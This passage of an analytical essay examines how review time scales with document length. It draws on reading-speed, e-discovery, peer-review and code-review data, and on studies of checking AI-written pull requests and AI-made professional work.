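The table assumes that people read a long text as fast as a short one. The studies gave no sign that people read short texts faster, although Brysbaert had suspected that they might read quickly for a minute and then settle into a slower pace. Short tests did produce more scattered results. Reading time therefore seems to grow in proportion to the number of words, at least up to about an hour of reading. The studies used different texts and readers, so comparing them could miss a modest slowdown from fatigue.

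If the reviewer reads everything, the minimum reading time limits how long review time can grow more slowly than the number of pages. Suppose a 10-page report takes two hours to review, and review time grows with the square root of the number of pages. A review of about 330 pages then takes 11.4 hours, just enough to read the report once at the average pace. For 1,000 pages, the formula gives 20 hours, but reading at that pace takes 35. Carver put skimming at 450 words a minute, and at that speed 1,000 pages take 18.5 hours. To keep to the formula beyond about 330 pages, the reviewer has to skim or skip pages, so the exponent of 0.5 describes a different kind of review than it does at 10 pages.

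### Documents per hour in lawsuits

In US lawsuits, each side must hand over documents relevant to the other side's requests, a process called discovery. Attorneys traditionally read every document that might qualify and mark it as relevant or not. Pace and Zakaras (2012), in *Where the Money Goes*, studied what discovery costs large companies. According to a summary by CloudNine, which sells discovery software, their data covered 57 large document productions at eight Fortune 200 companies, and review was the largest expense.

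*Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery* (Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot, 2010) describes a review of documents that the Department of Justice requested when Verizon bought MCI. In about four months, 225 attorneys reviewed 1,600,047 items. The review cost $13.6 million, or about $8.50 a document.

The best-known figures for working time per document come from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a US government programme that compares search methods. In 2008, volunteers, mostly law students, judged an average of 21.5 documents an hour. The following year, a team from the University of Waterloo in Canada worked much faster using software. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) reports the team's times for two stages of the work. The last column shows how many words a person could read in that time at 238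 words a minute.

| Reviewers | Time per document | Documents per hour | Words readable in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| TREC volunteers, 2008 | 2.8 minutes | 21.5 | 660 |
| Waterloo, searching for relevant documents | 22 seconds | 164 | 87 |
| Waterloo, judging documents ranked by software | 3 seconds | 1,200 | 12 |

The fastest rate is more than 50 times the slowest. Waterloo's reviewers usually decided at a glance. They saw excerpts in the search stage and coded each document with a single keystroke in the ranked stage.

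If reviewers work at a constant rate per document, review time grows in proportion to the number of documents. At 21.5 documents an hour, Verizon's 1.6 million items would take about 74,000 hours. The relationship is proportional because reviewers can judge most documents without knowing what is in the others, as with a batch of invoices.

But the same rate is almost no help in estimating how long one long document takes. Suppose a reviewer gets through 99 emails of 200 words and one contract of 25,000 words in two hours, a rate of 50 documents an hour. The reviewer may have spent a minute on each email and 21 minutes on the contract, or ten seconds on each email and 103 minutes on the contract. The contract is 125 times as long as an email, so the exponent relating review time to length is 0.6 in the first case and 1.3 in the second. Estimating the exponent for a long report from legal records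 would require the length of each document and the time spent on it.

### How much reviewers miss at these speeds

Legal review also differs from checking AI-made work because the attorney decides whether a document is relevant, not whether it is correct. This is a simpler task, yet reviewers disagree a lot. About two years after the Verizon review, two teams of five experienced reviewers each went through the same random sample of 5,000 documents, and the teams disagreed about 1,487 of them. The original attorneys had marked 9.8% of the sample as relevant, while the two teams marked 24% and 29%. Barnett and Godjevac, consultants in the discovery business, also report low agreement between teams that reviewed the same documents.

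Grossman and Cormack estimated that reviewers reading an entire collection of 836,165 Enron emails and attachments would have found an average of 59% of the relevant documents across five document requests. The figure ranged from 25% to 80% depending on the request.

Few of these misses were hard cases. Grossman and Cormack examined 211 relevant documents that professional reviewers had rejected. They judged that 65% were relevant under any reasonable reading of the request, 31% were rejected because reviewers misread the instructions, and only 4% were debatable. In one plain error, the request concerned the destruction of documents, and a reviewer rejected an email whose writer said he would be shredding until 11am. Grossman and Cormack list fatigue and inattention among the possible causes of the plain errors, and cite visual search research showing that people miss targets more often when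 targets are rare.

The rarity of relevant documents matters for the exponent because it can increase with length. If a collection grows tenfold but contains the same number of relevant documents, they become ten times as rare, and a reviewer working at the same speed may catch fewer of them. Review time would then grow in proportion to the collection, but the time needed to keep the detection rate constant would grow faster.

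### Letting software choose what people read

In *technology-assisted review*, people read a small part of the collection and software sorts the rest. Waterloo's team began by searching for relevant documents and judging what it found. A program learned from those judgments, scored every other document for its likely relevance, and showed the team the highest-scoring ones first. The team's new judgments improved the scores. Finally, the team used the scores to decide how many documents to hand over.

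Waterloo handled four of the requests for the Enron collection, and H5, a legal search company, handled another with its own method. People read between 4,369 and 34,446 documents for each of these five requests, or 1.9% of the collection on average. The results were at least as good as if people had read the whole collection.

| Average over five requests | Software-assisted review | Reading everything |
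|---|---|---|
| Share of the collection people read | 1.9% | 100% |
| Share of relevant documents found | 76.7% | 59.3% |
| Share of selected documents that were relevant | 84.7% | 31.7% |

Only the difference in the last row is statistically significant. Cormack was also part of the Waterloo team whose work the article evaluates. The official answers were the manual reviewers' own judgments, except where a participating team appealed and a senior attorney decided the outcome. The teams had reason to appeal judgments that counted against them, which may have biased the comparison in their favour.

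Waterloo spent about 118 hours on four requests, or about 30 hours each. Reading the whole collection for one request would take 5,100 hours at 22 seconds a document, or about 700 hours at three seconds. H5 declined to say how many hours it had spent.

The number of documents people read depended more on the request than on the size of the collection. Waterloo's four requests drew on the same 836,165 documents, but the team read eight times as many for one as for another. In 2008, H5 read 7,992 documents from a collection of 6.9 million, fewer than half the 20,000 it read the following year from a collection an eighth of the size. It also found a smaller share of the relevant documents in 2008, 62% against 76%, so it might have had to read more that year to find as large a share.

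### Checking the pile that nobody read

Someone still has to check what the software missed, because people are poor judges of how complete their own searches are. Roitblat and colleagues describe a 1985 study by Blair and Maron in which legal teams searched about 40,000 documents concerning a train accident. The teams thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had found about 20%.

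The usual remedy is to read a random sample of the discarded documents, as in an audit, but with a very low tolerable error rate. On average across the five Enron requests, people read 15,521 documents, and the review found about 6,750 relevant ones and left about 820,000 unread. Finding no relevant documents in a sample of 300 would rule out a 1% rate of missed documents, but that would not be enough here, because 1% of 820,000 is 8,200 documents, more than the review found.

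To show that the review found at least three quarters of the relevant documents, the lawyers must use a sample to rule out more than about 2,250 missed ones, or 0.27% of the pile. A sample of about 1,090 documents is enough if none of them is relevant. But if the review did as well as these five, a sample of that size would contain two or three relevant documents on average, so the lawyers would need a larger one.

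How the total grows then depends on what a larger collection contains:

- **Ten times as many documents, ten times as many relevant ones.** People have to read ten times as many documents, but the sample stays at about 1,090. The total rises from 16,600 documents to 156,300, an exponent of 0.97.
- **Ten times as many documents, no more relevant ones.** People read the same 15,521, but the same number of missed documents is now a tenth of the share of the pile, so the sample grows to about 11,100. The total rises to 26,600, an exponent of 0.2. The exponent moves towards 1 as the collection grows further and the sample becomes most of the work.

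Software-assisted review therefore cuts the coefficient b by a large factor, but it lowers the exponent only when the extra material is mostly irrelevant. Reviewing an agent's work is similar when only a few entries in a long log matter and the software can recognise them.

Measuring quality can also take longer than the review itself. To score the teams, the TREC organisers had people judge a sample of about 7,000 documents. At the 2008 volunteers' pace, this would take about 326 hours, nearly three times as long as Waterloo spent on all four of its requests.

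### Hours per manuscript in peer review

Journal referees, like reviewers of a research report, read one long document at a time. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) collects several estimates of how long they take. A 2008 survey found an average of 8.5 hours per review, and a 2009 survey of 3,597 reviewers found an average of 6. A 2016 survey, cited from Publons, a website where researchers record their reviews, found a median of 5. Austrian social scientists reported an average of 7.35 hours in *The political economy of academic publishing*, and respondents in *Scientific sinkhole* reported about 4 hours for a first review and 2 for reviewing the revised manuscript.

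All these figures are what reviewers remember or estimate. Aczel and colleagues chose 6 hours per review for their own calculation partly because people tend to overestimate how long they work. They multiply it by 21.8 million reviews to get about 131 million hours of refereeing in 2020, whether a manuscript has 5 pages or 50. An average like this can't show how review time changes with manuscript length.

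Reading is a small part of refereeing. An 8,000-word manuscript takes about 34 minutes to read at the average pace, and a 5-hour review lasts about nine times as long. The rest of the time goes into checking, thinking, looking things up and writing the report. A referee can therefore review a much longer manuscript in the same time by cutting back on everything except reading.

Suppose a referee spends a fixed five hours on each manuscript, as the earlier reviewer spent 30 minutes on each task, but first reads the whole manuscript at average speed. The table applies the same search curve to the time left after reading, with errors getting harder to find in proportion to length. It starts from a 95% chance of catching a given error in a 10-page manuscript.

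| Manuscript | Reading | Time left for checking | Checking per page | Chance of catching a given error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 pages | 21 minutes | 279 minutes | 28 minutes | 95% |
| 20 pages | 42 minutes | 258 minutes | 13 minutes | 75% |
| 50 pages | 105 minutes | 195 minutes | 4 minutes | 34% |
| 100 pages | 210 minutes | 90 minutes | under 1 minute | 9% |

Referees also notice errors while they read, so their real chances of catching one are probably higher, but those chances would still fall as manuscripts get longer. A survey would record only the constant five hours, not this decline.

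### Cheaper pages or thinner checking

A flat or nearly flat curve could also arise because long manuscripts really do take less time per page to review. Much of a referee's work depends little on length, such as judging whether the question matters and whether earlier papers have already answered it. If that work takes 3 hours and each page takes 4 minutes, a 30-page manuscript needs 5 hours and a 60-page one needs 7. The apparent exponent is about 0.5, even though the referee checks every page equally well.

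The shorter time for second reviews fits this account, since a referee who already knows the paper doesn't have to get oriented again. But a second review may also cover only the changes, so the two hours saved can't tell us how long getting oriented takes.

For peer review, the larger part of the explanation is probably that referees allow a fixed amount of time. Journals rarely pay them, and Aczel and colleagues know of no university with an explicit policy on how much time staff should spend reviewing. Referees therefore decide for themselves when to stop, and they have to fit a long manuscript around the rest of their work just as they do a short one. Neither they nor the editor learn from the process which errors they missed.

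Long mathematical papers would best distinguish between the two explanations, because a proof fails if any essential step does. A referee who approved a 140-page proof after five hours would have had time only to read it once, at the speed of ordinary prose, without checking any of it. If referees spend weeks on such papers, then careful checking does take longer for longer papers, regardless of the average across all journals.

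The legal evidence is also a reason not to treat the time reviewers spend as the time they need. Professional reviewers whose job was to judge every document rejected many that were plainly relevant, and their speed did not reveal these errors. Grossman and Cormack could detect them only because a senior attorney had settled the disputed cases. Surveys of referees' hours have no such check. Unless referees examine long manuscripts as closely as short ones, a low exponent estimated from those surveys would therefore be a lower bound on the exponent for review at a fixed standard.

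## Code review time against the size of the change

Referees report their hours from memory, but code review platforms record when each change arrived, who commented on it and when the project accepted it. Researchers can therefore study hundreds of thousands of reviews at once. Most of these studies measure *elapsed time*, from the submission of a change until the project merges it into the main version of the code. This includes the wait for a reviewer, nights and weekends, automated tests and the author's revisions. R in the formula counts only the reviewer's working time, or *active review time*.

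If a reviewer opens a change at 4 p.m. on Friday, reads for 20 minutes and approves it at 9 a.m. on Monday, the platform records 65 hours. It would also record 65 hours if the change were ten times as long and the reviewer read for 200 minutes.

### Inspection rates

The older literature concerns working time. *Design and Code Inspections to Reduce Errors in Program Development* (1976), by IBM engineer Michael Fagan, describes a formal procedure for finding errors in code. A team of about four people reads the code separately, then meets to go through it line by line. For systems software, Fagan gave rates of about 125 lines an hour for the reading and 150 for the meeting. At those rates, 1,000 lines take each person about 15 hours and the team about 59. Because teams find fewer errors as they tire, Fagan advised limiting meetings to two hours, so 1,000 lines need four meetings.

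If a team reviews a fixed number of lines per hour, review time is proportional to the number of lines, an exponent of 1. But the fixed rate is a planning assumption, not evidence that a team reviewing 150 lines an hour catches the same share of errors in a large program as in a small one.

SmartBear, which sells code-review software, published the best-known later study, described in Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006). It covered 2,500 reviews of 3.2 million lines of code by about 50 developers at Cisco over ten months. SmartBear reports that when reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases, and it recommends reviewing no more than 200 to 400 lines at a time.

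If careful reading really is limited to 450 lines an hour, 100 lines need at least 13 minutes, 1,000 need 2.2 hours and 10,000 need 22 hours. Review time at a fixed standard would then grow at least in proportion to the number of lines.

The Cisco data are weaker evidence for such a limit than they look, because they count only the defects reviewers found, and nobody knew how many the code had. Simple code contains fewer defects and is also quicker to read, so fast reviews would find fewer defects per line even if speed had no effect on detection. SmartBear also had a commercial interest in persuading companies to organise their reviews.

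### Size and time to merge in open-source projects

Guidelines for programmers usually recommend small changes, partly because people expect them to be reviewed faster. Kudrjavets, Nagappan and Rastogi (2022) tested that belief in *Do Small Code Changes Merge Faster?*, using 826,259 merged pull requests from 100 popular GitHub projects, ten for each of ten programming languages. They concluded that size and time to merge are unrelated.

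Their figures do show a weak relationship. The rank correlation, which would be 1 if larger changes always took longer and 0 if size made no difference, was 0.26. By language, it ranged from 0.20 in TypeScript to 0.37 in Python. In the eight projects they checked on two other review platforms, the correlation with time to acceptance ranged from 0.11 to 0.32.

The published percentiles allow a rough estimate of the exponent, which a correlation alone does not give. The table lists the percentiles alongside the time one person would need to read that many lines at Fagan's meeting rate and at SmartBear's limit.

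| Percentile | Lines changed | Reading at 150 lines an hour | Reading at 450 lines an hour | Time to merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50th | 22 | 9 minutes | 3 minutes | 18 hours |
| 75th | 101 | 40 minutes | 13 minutes | 82 hours |
| 90th | 381 | 2.5 hours | 51 minutes | 318 hours |

Size and time to merge have almost the same spread, with the 90th percentile 17 or 18 times the median in both. If their relationship is a straight line on a logarithmic scale, its slope therefore equals their correlation. Time to merge then grows roughly as the number of lines to the power 0.26, so a change ten times as large takes about 1.8 times as long to merge. This estimate assumes that the whole distribution behaves like its upper half.

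An exponent of 0.26 still supports the conclusion that splitting a change won't get it merged sooner. A 400-line change would take about 1.4 times as long as a 100-line one, so four 100-line changes merged one after another would take nearly three times as long as the single large change.

The exponent for elapsed time is a poor guide to how long reviewers work, because reading is such a small part of the total. Suppose every change waits 18 hours and the reviewer then reads at 150 lines an hour. A 22-line change takes 18.1 hours and a 220-line change takes 19.5, so the exponent for elapsed time is only 0.03 even though reading time grows tenfold. The actual exponent of 0.26 is larger, perhaps because reviewers put off large changes or because authors have more to revise. Kudrjavets and colleagues cite a study of the Linux kernel that found a link between the size of a change and the time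 to review it, but none with the time to integrate it.

Large changes also tend to differ in kind from small ones. Of 100 unusually large pull requests that Kudrjavets and colleagues examined, only 31 consisted of new code, while 55 moved or renamed existing code, copied accepted changes to another version, updated outside packages, merged branches or removed dead code. A reviewer can check much of the second group by confirming that one rule was applied throughout. If the large changes in a sample are mostly mechanical and the small ones are mostly new logic, review time will seem to grow slowly with lines changed, even if it grows in proportion to length for code of the same kind.

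Differences between organisations can reverse the relationship between change size and review time. The median pull request in company-owned projects was 43 lines and took about 14 hours to merge. In other projects it was 20 lines and took about 17 hours. Comparing the two medians gives an exponent of about −0.27, although the correlation within each group was positive, at 0.25 and 0.27. Company projects probably merge faster because employees have deadlines, while volunteers review when they have time.

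### The DeputyDev trial

The lowest correlations come from a trial of an AI code reviewer at TATA 1mg, an Indian health-care company. Khare, Saini and colleagues (*DeputyDev*, 2025) randomly divided pull requests into three groups of about 240 over 30 days and gave one group automatic AI reviews. The correlation between lines changed and review time was 0.095 in the AI-reviewed group, and 0.004 and 0.052 in the two control groups.

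The trial measured review time as elapsed time, which averaged between 198 and 278 hours per pull request. For comparison, Khare and colleagues cite an estimate that developers spend about 41 minutes a day on code review. The median was under an hour in every group, so a small number of pull requests that stayed open for weeks dominated the averages. If the reported correlations are ordinary ones, which give extreme values the most weight, the same pull requests dominated them too.

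Khare and colleagues also excluded the largest quarter of the trial's pull requests and the smallest tenth, and the narrower range of sizes pushed the correlations towards zero. With about 240 pull requests in a group, chance alone can move a correlation by about 0.13 in either direction.

In one control group, review time per line fell from 21 hours for changes of up to 50 lines to 0.58 hours for changes of 201 to 500 lines. These figures are far from working time because they include long waits. Dividing a long wait by a small number of lines gives a large result, even if the size of the change has no effect on the wait.

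Khare and colleagues attribute the falling time per line to the fixed time it takes to switch to a new review. In their invented example, a 10-line change takes 10 minutes of active time and a 100-line change takes 50, so the exponent is 0.7. If an AI reviewer saves 5 minutes on each, they take 5 and 45 minutes and the exponent rises to 0.95, although each extra line still takes 27 seconds. Tools that cut the start-up time therefore make reviews seem to scale worse. Tools that speed up inspection have the opposite effect, as in the earlier example with a start-up time of 30 minutes. A company that adopts both kinds could see its estimated exponent move either way for reasons unrelated to how review time grows with length.

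### Size and the amount of discussion

The number of comments on a change should track a reviewer's effort more closely than elapsed time does, since waiting doesn't produce comments. Dao, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests*, counted the reviews and comments on each of 33,707 pull requests written by AI agents. This count had a correlation of about 0.6 with the size of the change, more than twice the correlation between time to merge and size in the GitHub study.

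Part of that correlation reflects differences between projects. Dao and colleagues tested how well size alone could identify the fifth of pull requests with the highest scores, using AUC, a measure that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. The AUC was 0.93 on later pull requests, but only 0.65 on repositories absent from the model's training data. Some repositories probably have both large changes and long discussions of every change, which makes size look like a better predictor of effort than it is within a single project.

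*Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (Pansuriya, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2026) used the same public dataset but included changes written by people. Its models used only what a maintainer can see when a pull request arrives. The length of the title and description best predicted whether a project would accept a change, while the lines and files it touched mattered more for how much review it received. All the features together explained only 20% of the variation in the number of comments and 12% of the variation in time to merge. Pansuriya and colleagues attribute much of the rest to factors outside the change, such as whether a reviewer is available and how the team works.

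The number of comments is an imperfect measure of review time. A reviewer who reads 500 lines carefully and finds nothing leaves the same approval as one who never opened the files. A larger change also has more places to comment, so the count may grow with size even if reviewers read each line less carefully.

Dao and colleagues found that 28.3% of the agents' pull requests merged within a minute, too quickly for anyone to have checked them after submission. Their median size was 68 changed lines, which would take 27 minutes to read at Fagan's meeting rate and 9 minutes at SmartBear's limit. Someone may have read the code before the agent submitted it, but the platform doesn't record that time. The other pull requests were larger, with a median of 104 lines, so including those merged within a minute in a data set would add many near-zero times among the smaller changes and make elapsed time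 seem to grow faster with size.

### What changed at one company as AI wrote more of the code

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed record of code review under a growing volume of AI-written code. It covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set out to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, AI tools had written about 90% of the pull requests, according to the company's own labels.

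After June 2025, the median AI-written change was 66 lines, compared with 41 for other changes. When He and colleagues compared changes by the same author in the same month and adjusted for size, AI-written changes took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge or rejection. They drew about 9% more human comments but went through no more rounds of revision. The delay could come from more careful reading, harder problems or reviewers putting AI-written changes aside for longer.

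The comparison already adjusts for size, so the 20% resembles an increase in the coefficient b and is not evidence about the exponent. It would still distort an estimate of the exponent that ignored who wrote the code. If elapsed time grows as lines to the power 0.26, as in the open-source projects, and AI-written changes take 20% longer at any size, the 66-line AI change takes about 36% longer than the 41-line human one. Comparing those two changes would then give an exponent of 0.64 instead of 0.26.

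A second change at the company distorts the estimate in the opposite direction. The number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with at least one written comment from a person fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviews took up much of the work, and the share of pull requests receiving them rose from about 19% to 84%. These shares cover all pull requests, not only the AI-written ones.

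Over roughly the same period, the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. If each change that a person reviewed took active time in proportion to its length, the average time per pull request, counting unreviewed ones as zero, would rise by only a third while length rose by three quarters. The apparent exponent would be about 0.5, or slightly negative if only the reviews with written comments took any time. Someone analysing the company's working hours could wrongly conclude that long changes had become quick to check, when in fact people had stopped checking many of them.

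He and colleagues found no sign that quality collapsed. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They caution that these measures miss problems that develop slowly, such as code becoming harder to maintain. The evidence is consistent with automated reviewers catching much of what people used to catch, but also with errors that have not surfaced yet.

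### Where an AI reviewer saves time

In February 2025 GitHub introduced Copilot Reviewer, an AI system that comments on pull requests before a person decides whether to merge them. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied its effects in 3,937 repositories, mainly of Python code. They modelled the *merge rate*, the chance that a pull request still open at a given moment merges in the next. This let them include pull requests that never merged, which studies of time to merge leave out. If large changes go unmerged more often, leaving them out understates the effect of size.

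Among changes without an AI review, the merge rate fell by 9.6% for each increase in added lines by a factor of about 2.7. For ten times as many added lines, the rate was about 21% lower. If an open pull request were equally likely to merge on its first day and its hundredth, elapsed time would grow as added lines to the power 0.1. But many changes merge within hours and others stay open for months, so the chance of merging falls with age. If that chance were inversely proportional to the square root of age, the exponent would be 0.2, which is close to the estimate from the GitHub study.

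For changes of average size, a Copilot review was associated with a merge rate about 16% higher. This advantage shrank by about 2% with each doubling of the added lines, so the merge rate fell slightly faster with size when Copilot had reviewed the change. Xu and colleagues suggest that large changes still need a person's attention and knowledge of the context. The DeputyDev trial also found its clearest savings on changes of up to 50 lines. Both results are consistent with AI shortening the routine part of a review while a person still has to read the change. But maintainers chose which changes to send to Copilot, so the association between Copilot review and merge rate may partly reflect their choices.

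The study provides almost no evidence about code written by AI agents. It separates human accounts from automated ones, but most of the automated accounts follow fixed rules, such as updating a package when a new version appears. Accounts run by AI agents submitted only 1.7% of the pull requests.

### The exponents these records support

For elapsed time, an exponent of 0.1 to 0.3 in lines changed fits the large open-source data sets, and the DeputyDev trial is too small and too noisy to narrow that range. The exponent is useful for planning a release date, but it doesn't show how reviewers' working time grows with the size of a change, because a change can wait a week for a reviewer who needs ten minutes, and none of the pull-request studies timed reviewers at work.

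The inspection tradition suggests that active review time at a fixed standard grows with an exponent of at least 1 in lines of code, or about 0.87 in hours of work by COCOMO's estimate, if careful readers have a maximum speed that doesn't depend on the size of the change. Such a maximum is plausible, but the figure of 450 lines an hour is uncertain. Mechanical changes can be checked much faster, while changes whose parts interact may require a slower pace as they grow. The Chromium guide's remark that review time rises disproportionately with size may be right about changes whose parts interact, and a weak correlation between size and time to merge can't refute it.

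A correlation near zero would also be expected if reviewers gave large changes too little time, like the earlier reviewer who spent 30 minutes on every task. Reading a 100-line change in half an hour means reading 200 lines an hour, but reading a 1,000-line change in that time means reading 2,000 lines an hour, more than four times SmartBear's limit.

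## Review of AI-made professional work, and how much checking a reviewer chooses to do

For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), OpenAI timed professionals as they graded AI-made reports, spreadsheets, slide decks and other office work. The benchmark has 1,320 tasks drawn from the work of experienced people in 44 occupations, and 220 of the tasks are public. On average, an expert needs 404 minutes to do one of the public tasks, and a grader took 109 minutes to assess the results, which gives a review ratio of 27%.

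The 404 minutes is an estimate by the experts who wrote the tasks of how long the work takes in real life, and others in the same occupation checked it. The 109 minutes comes from software that logged the graders' time, and it covers only the first time each grader worked on a given task. If the experts overstated their hours, the true ratio of grading time to task time is above 27%. But in a separate table, Patwardhan and colleagues give an average of 9.5 hours for the same 220 tasks, which would make the ratio 19%.

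Grading is also a different job from approving work for use. Graders saw the request, the source files and two or more unlabelled deliverables, then ranked them and explained their choice. Reading several versions takes longer than reading one, but a grader can rank two reports without finding every error in either, while someone about to send a report to a client has to keep looking for errors. Approving a single deliverable could therefore take more or less than 109 minutes. Even after this much reading, two graders of the same deliverable agreed only 71% of the time.

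### One pair of averages

These averages give one point, at 6.7 hours of work and 1.8 hours of review, and a curve with any exponent can pass through it. The table extends three such curves to a 50-hour task, assuming no start-up time.

| Exponent | Review time for a 50-hour task | Review ratio | Limit on the speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 hours | 10% | 10 times |
| 1 | 13.5 hours | 27% | 3.7 times |
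| 1.5 | 37 hours | 74% | 1.4 times |

The last column uses a point Lijo makes about the same data. If an expert reviews every output, the review time limits how much faster the expert can work, however good or quick the AI is. With 404 minutes of work and 109 minutes of review, the expert can work at most about 3.7 times as fast. Whether this limit rises or falls for longer tasks depends only on the exponent.

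The 220 tasks range from half an hour to 100 hours, so the individual grading times could show how review time changes with task length. Patwardhan and colleagues report that the AI models' win rates fall steadily as tasks get longer, but they give only an overall average for grading time.

A newer study, *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026), recorded how long experts took on the same 220 tasks to measure the economic value of AI output per unit of energy. For each task, one expert worked without AI, with time recorded separately for reading the prompt, using the source files, doing the work and checking it. A different expert did the task with an AI chatbot, with active time recorded separately from time spent waiting for the AI.

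Neither record is a review time in the sense of R, because people who check their own work already understand it, and the active time of the expert with a chatbot includes prompting and correction. Zeinali and colleagues use the times to put a dollar value on the AI's output, and neither study reports the slope of checking time against task length.

### How long it pays to check

Lijo's model approaches the question from the other side, by asking how long a sensible reviewer would choose to check. It uses five quantities:

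- q, the chance that the draft contains a serious error (the model allows at most one)
- κ, the average number of minutes it takes to find an error that is there
- V, the number of minutes the reviewer spends checking
- r, the number of minutes it takes to repair an error the reviewer finds (Lijo writes R, which already stands for review time)
- c, the number of minutes an error costs later if the reviewer misses it

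As before, the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ). The reviewer chooses V to make the expected total as small as possible, counting the time spent checking, the repairs and the cost of missed errors. One more minute of checking costs a minute and saves an expected

q·(c − r)·e^(−V/κ)/κ

minutes. The saving shrinks as V grows, because an error that has survived a long search is probably not there or is hard to find. The reviewer should stop when the saving is down to one minute, which gives

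V = κ·ln(q/q†), where q† = κ/(c − r)

If the error rate q is below q†, even the first minute of checking doesn't pay.

In Lijo's example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if it gets through, so q† is 5/590, or about 0.85%. The best checking time is 12.3 minutes if 10% of drafts contain an error, 20.4 minutes if 50% do, and less than one minute if 1% do.

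A reviewer who follows this rule lets the same share of drafts through with an error, 0.85%, at every error rate above q†. A more accurate AI saves such a reviewer time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate, until it becomes so accurate that checking stops. The reviewer catches 98% of errors when half the drafts contain one, but only 15% when one draft in a hundred does. Keeping the share of drafts that pass with an error constant is therefore a different standard from keeping the detection rate constant, and it can lead to a different exponent.

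### Longer tasks in the same model

Lijo's model has no term for task length. Extending it, a step that Lijo does not take, requires an assumption about how the chance of an error grows with the work. The simplest is a *constant hazard*, which means that every hour of work carries the same risk of a serious error, whatever came before. Liang's chain of independent steps has this property. If the risk is h per hour, then

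q = 1 − e^(−h·L)

The table uses a risk of 5% per hour and Lijo's other figures for a 4-hour task. It then varies how κ and c change as tasks get longer.

| Task length | Chance of an error | Checking time if κ and c stay constant | If κ grows with length and c stays constant | If κ and c both grow with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 18% | 15 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 16 hours | 55% | 21 minutes | 56 minutes | 83 minutes |
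| 160 hours | nearly 100% | 24 minutes | 3.6 hours | 15.9 hours |

If κ and c stay constant, checking time levels off, because q can't go above 1. The exponent between 16 and 160 hours is 0.06. This could describe work with one decisive test that takes about as long for a large company as for a small one, such as whether two ledgers balance.

If errors take longer to find in longer work, but missing one still leads to ten hours of lost time, review time grows as task length to the power of 0.6 between 16 and 160 hours. The reviewer lets more errors through as tasks get longer, so about a third of the 160-hour projects go out with an error, compared with 0.85% of the 4-hour tasks. Checking time peaks at about 3.6 hours, for tasks of around 174 hours, and then falls. Beyond 472 hours the reviewer should not check at all, since finding an error would take longer than dealing with its consequences.

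If the cost of a missed error and the cost of repair also grow in proportion to task length, q† stays at 0.85% and checking time grows nearly in proportion to length. The exponent is 1.06 between 16 and 160 hours, and 1.2 between 4 and 16 hours because q is still rising there.

For most professional work, I expect something between the last two cases, because a mistake in a month-long project usually does more damage than one in a morning's work, but not necessarily forty times as much.

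The model allows only one error per draft, and this limit also matters more for long work. If a draft can contain several errors and the same minutes of checking can turn up any of them, the expected number of errors, h·L, replaces q. When κ and c stay constant, checking time then grows with the logarithm of length instead of levelling off, and the 160-hour project takes 34 minutes to check instead of 24. If κ and c both grow, it takes 23 hours instead of 16, and the exponent above 16 hours is about 1.2.

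### Does every hour carry the same risk?

In a rough test using the success rates in OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard implies. In October, agents succeeded on 46% of tasks that take people two to four hours and 35% of tasks that take four to eight. The tasks in the second group are about twice as long, so a constant hazard predicts a success rate of 46% squared, or 21%. In March, agents succeeded on 23% of the shorter tasks, which predicts 5% for the longer ones, but the actual rate was 13%.

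One explanation is that agents make fewer serious errors per hour once they are well into a task. Another is that the risk is constant within each task but differs between tasks. Suppose agents succeed on 80% of half of the shorter tasks and 12% of the other half, an average of 46%. If every task were twice as long, the rates would be 64% and 1.4%, an average of 33%, close to the actual 35%. People also choose which long tasks to hand over, and may pick those that suit an agent.

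Faults may also be more common early in a task. In the failed agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the median fault occurred 18% of the way through. If faults were equally likely at every point in a run, the first would typically come that early only if agents averaged nearly four faults per run.

This dispute hardly affects checking time for long tasks by error-prone agents, because that time depends only on the logarithm of q. If a fifth of 160-hour projects were free of serious errors, the 15.9 hours in the table would fall by about 45 minutes.

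The hazard matters much more when agents are reliable. At a risk of 0.1% per hour, with κ and c growing with length, a 4-hour task isn't worth checking, a 16-hour task is worth about 13 minutes of checking, and a 160-hour project is worth about 9.5 hours. Between 16 and 160 hours, checking time grows with an exponent of 1.7, compared with 1.06 for the agent with a 5% risk. A more reliable agent therefore takes less time to check at every length, but that time grows faster as tasks get longer.

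### AI reviewers that check everything or nothing

Lijo tested parts of the model on an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5. Each brief it received had nine figures from three companies' quarterly filings. Lijo had planted one error in some briefs and none in the others. The reviewer could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time, so checking the whole brief took nine lookups. It was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each error that reached the client as a loss of 10 hours. A full check therefore takes 27 minutes and saves time on average if more than 4.5% of briefs contain an error.

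In 120 reviews, Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate. The average number of lookups rose with the logarithm of that rate, as the model predicts, but almost no individual review followed the curve. In 96% of the reviews, the reviewer made either no lookups or all nine. At an error rate of 2%, three quarters of the reviews had no lookups, and at 10% or higher, every review had all nine. Partial checks would have been useful, since in a separate test one lookup caught 32% of the planted errors and three caught 48%.

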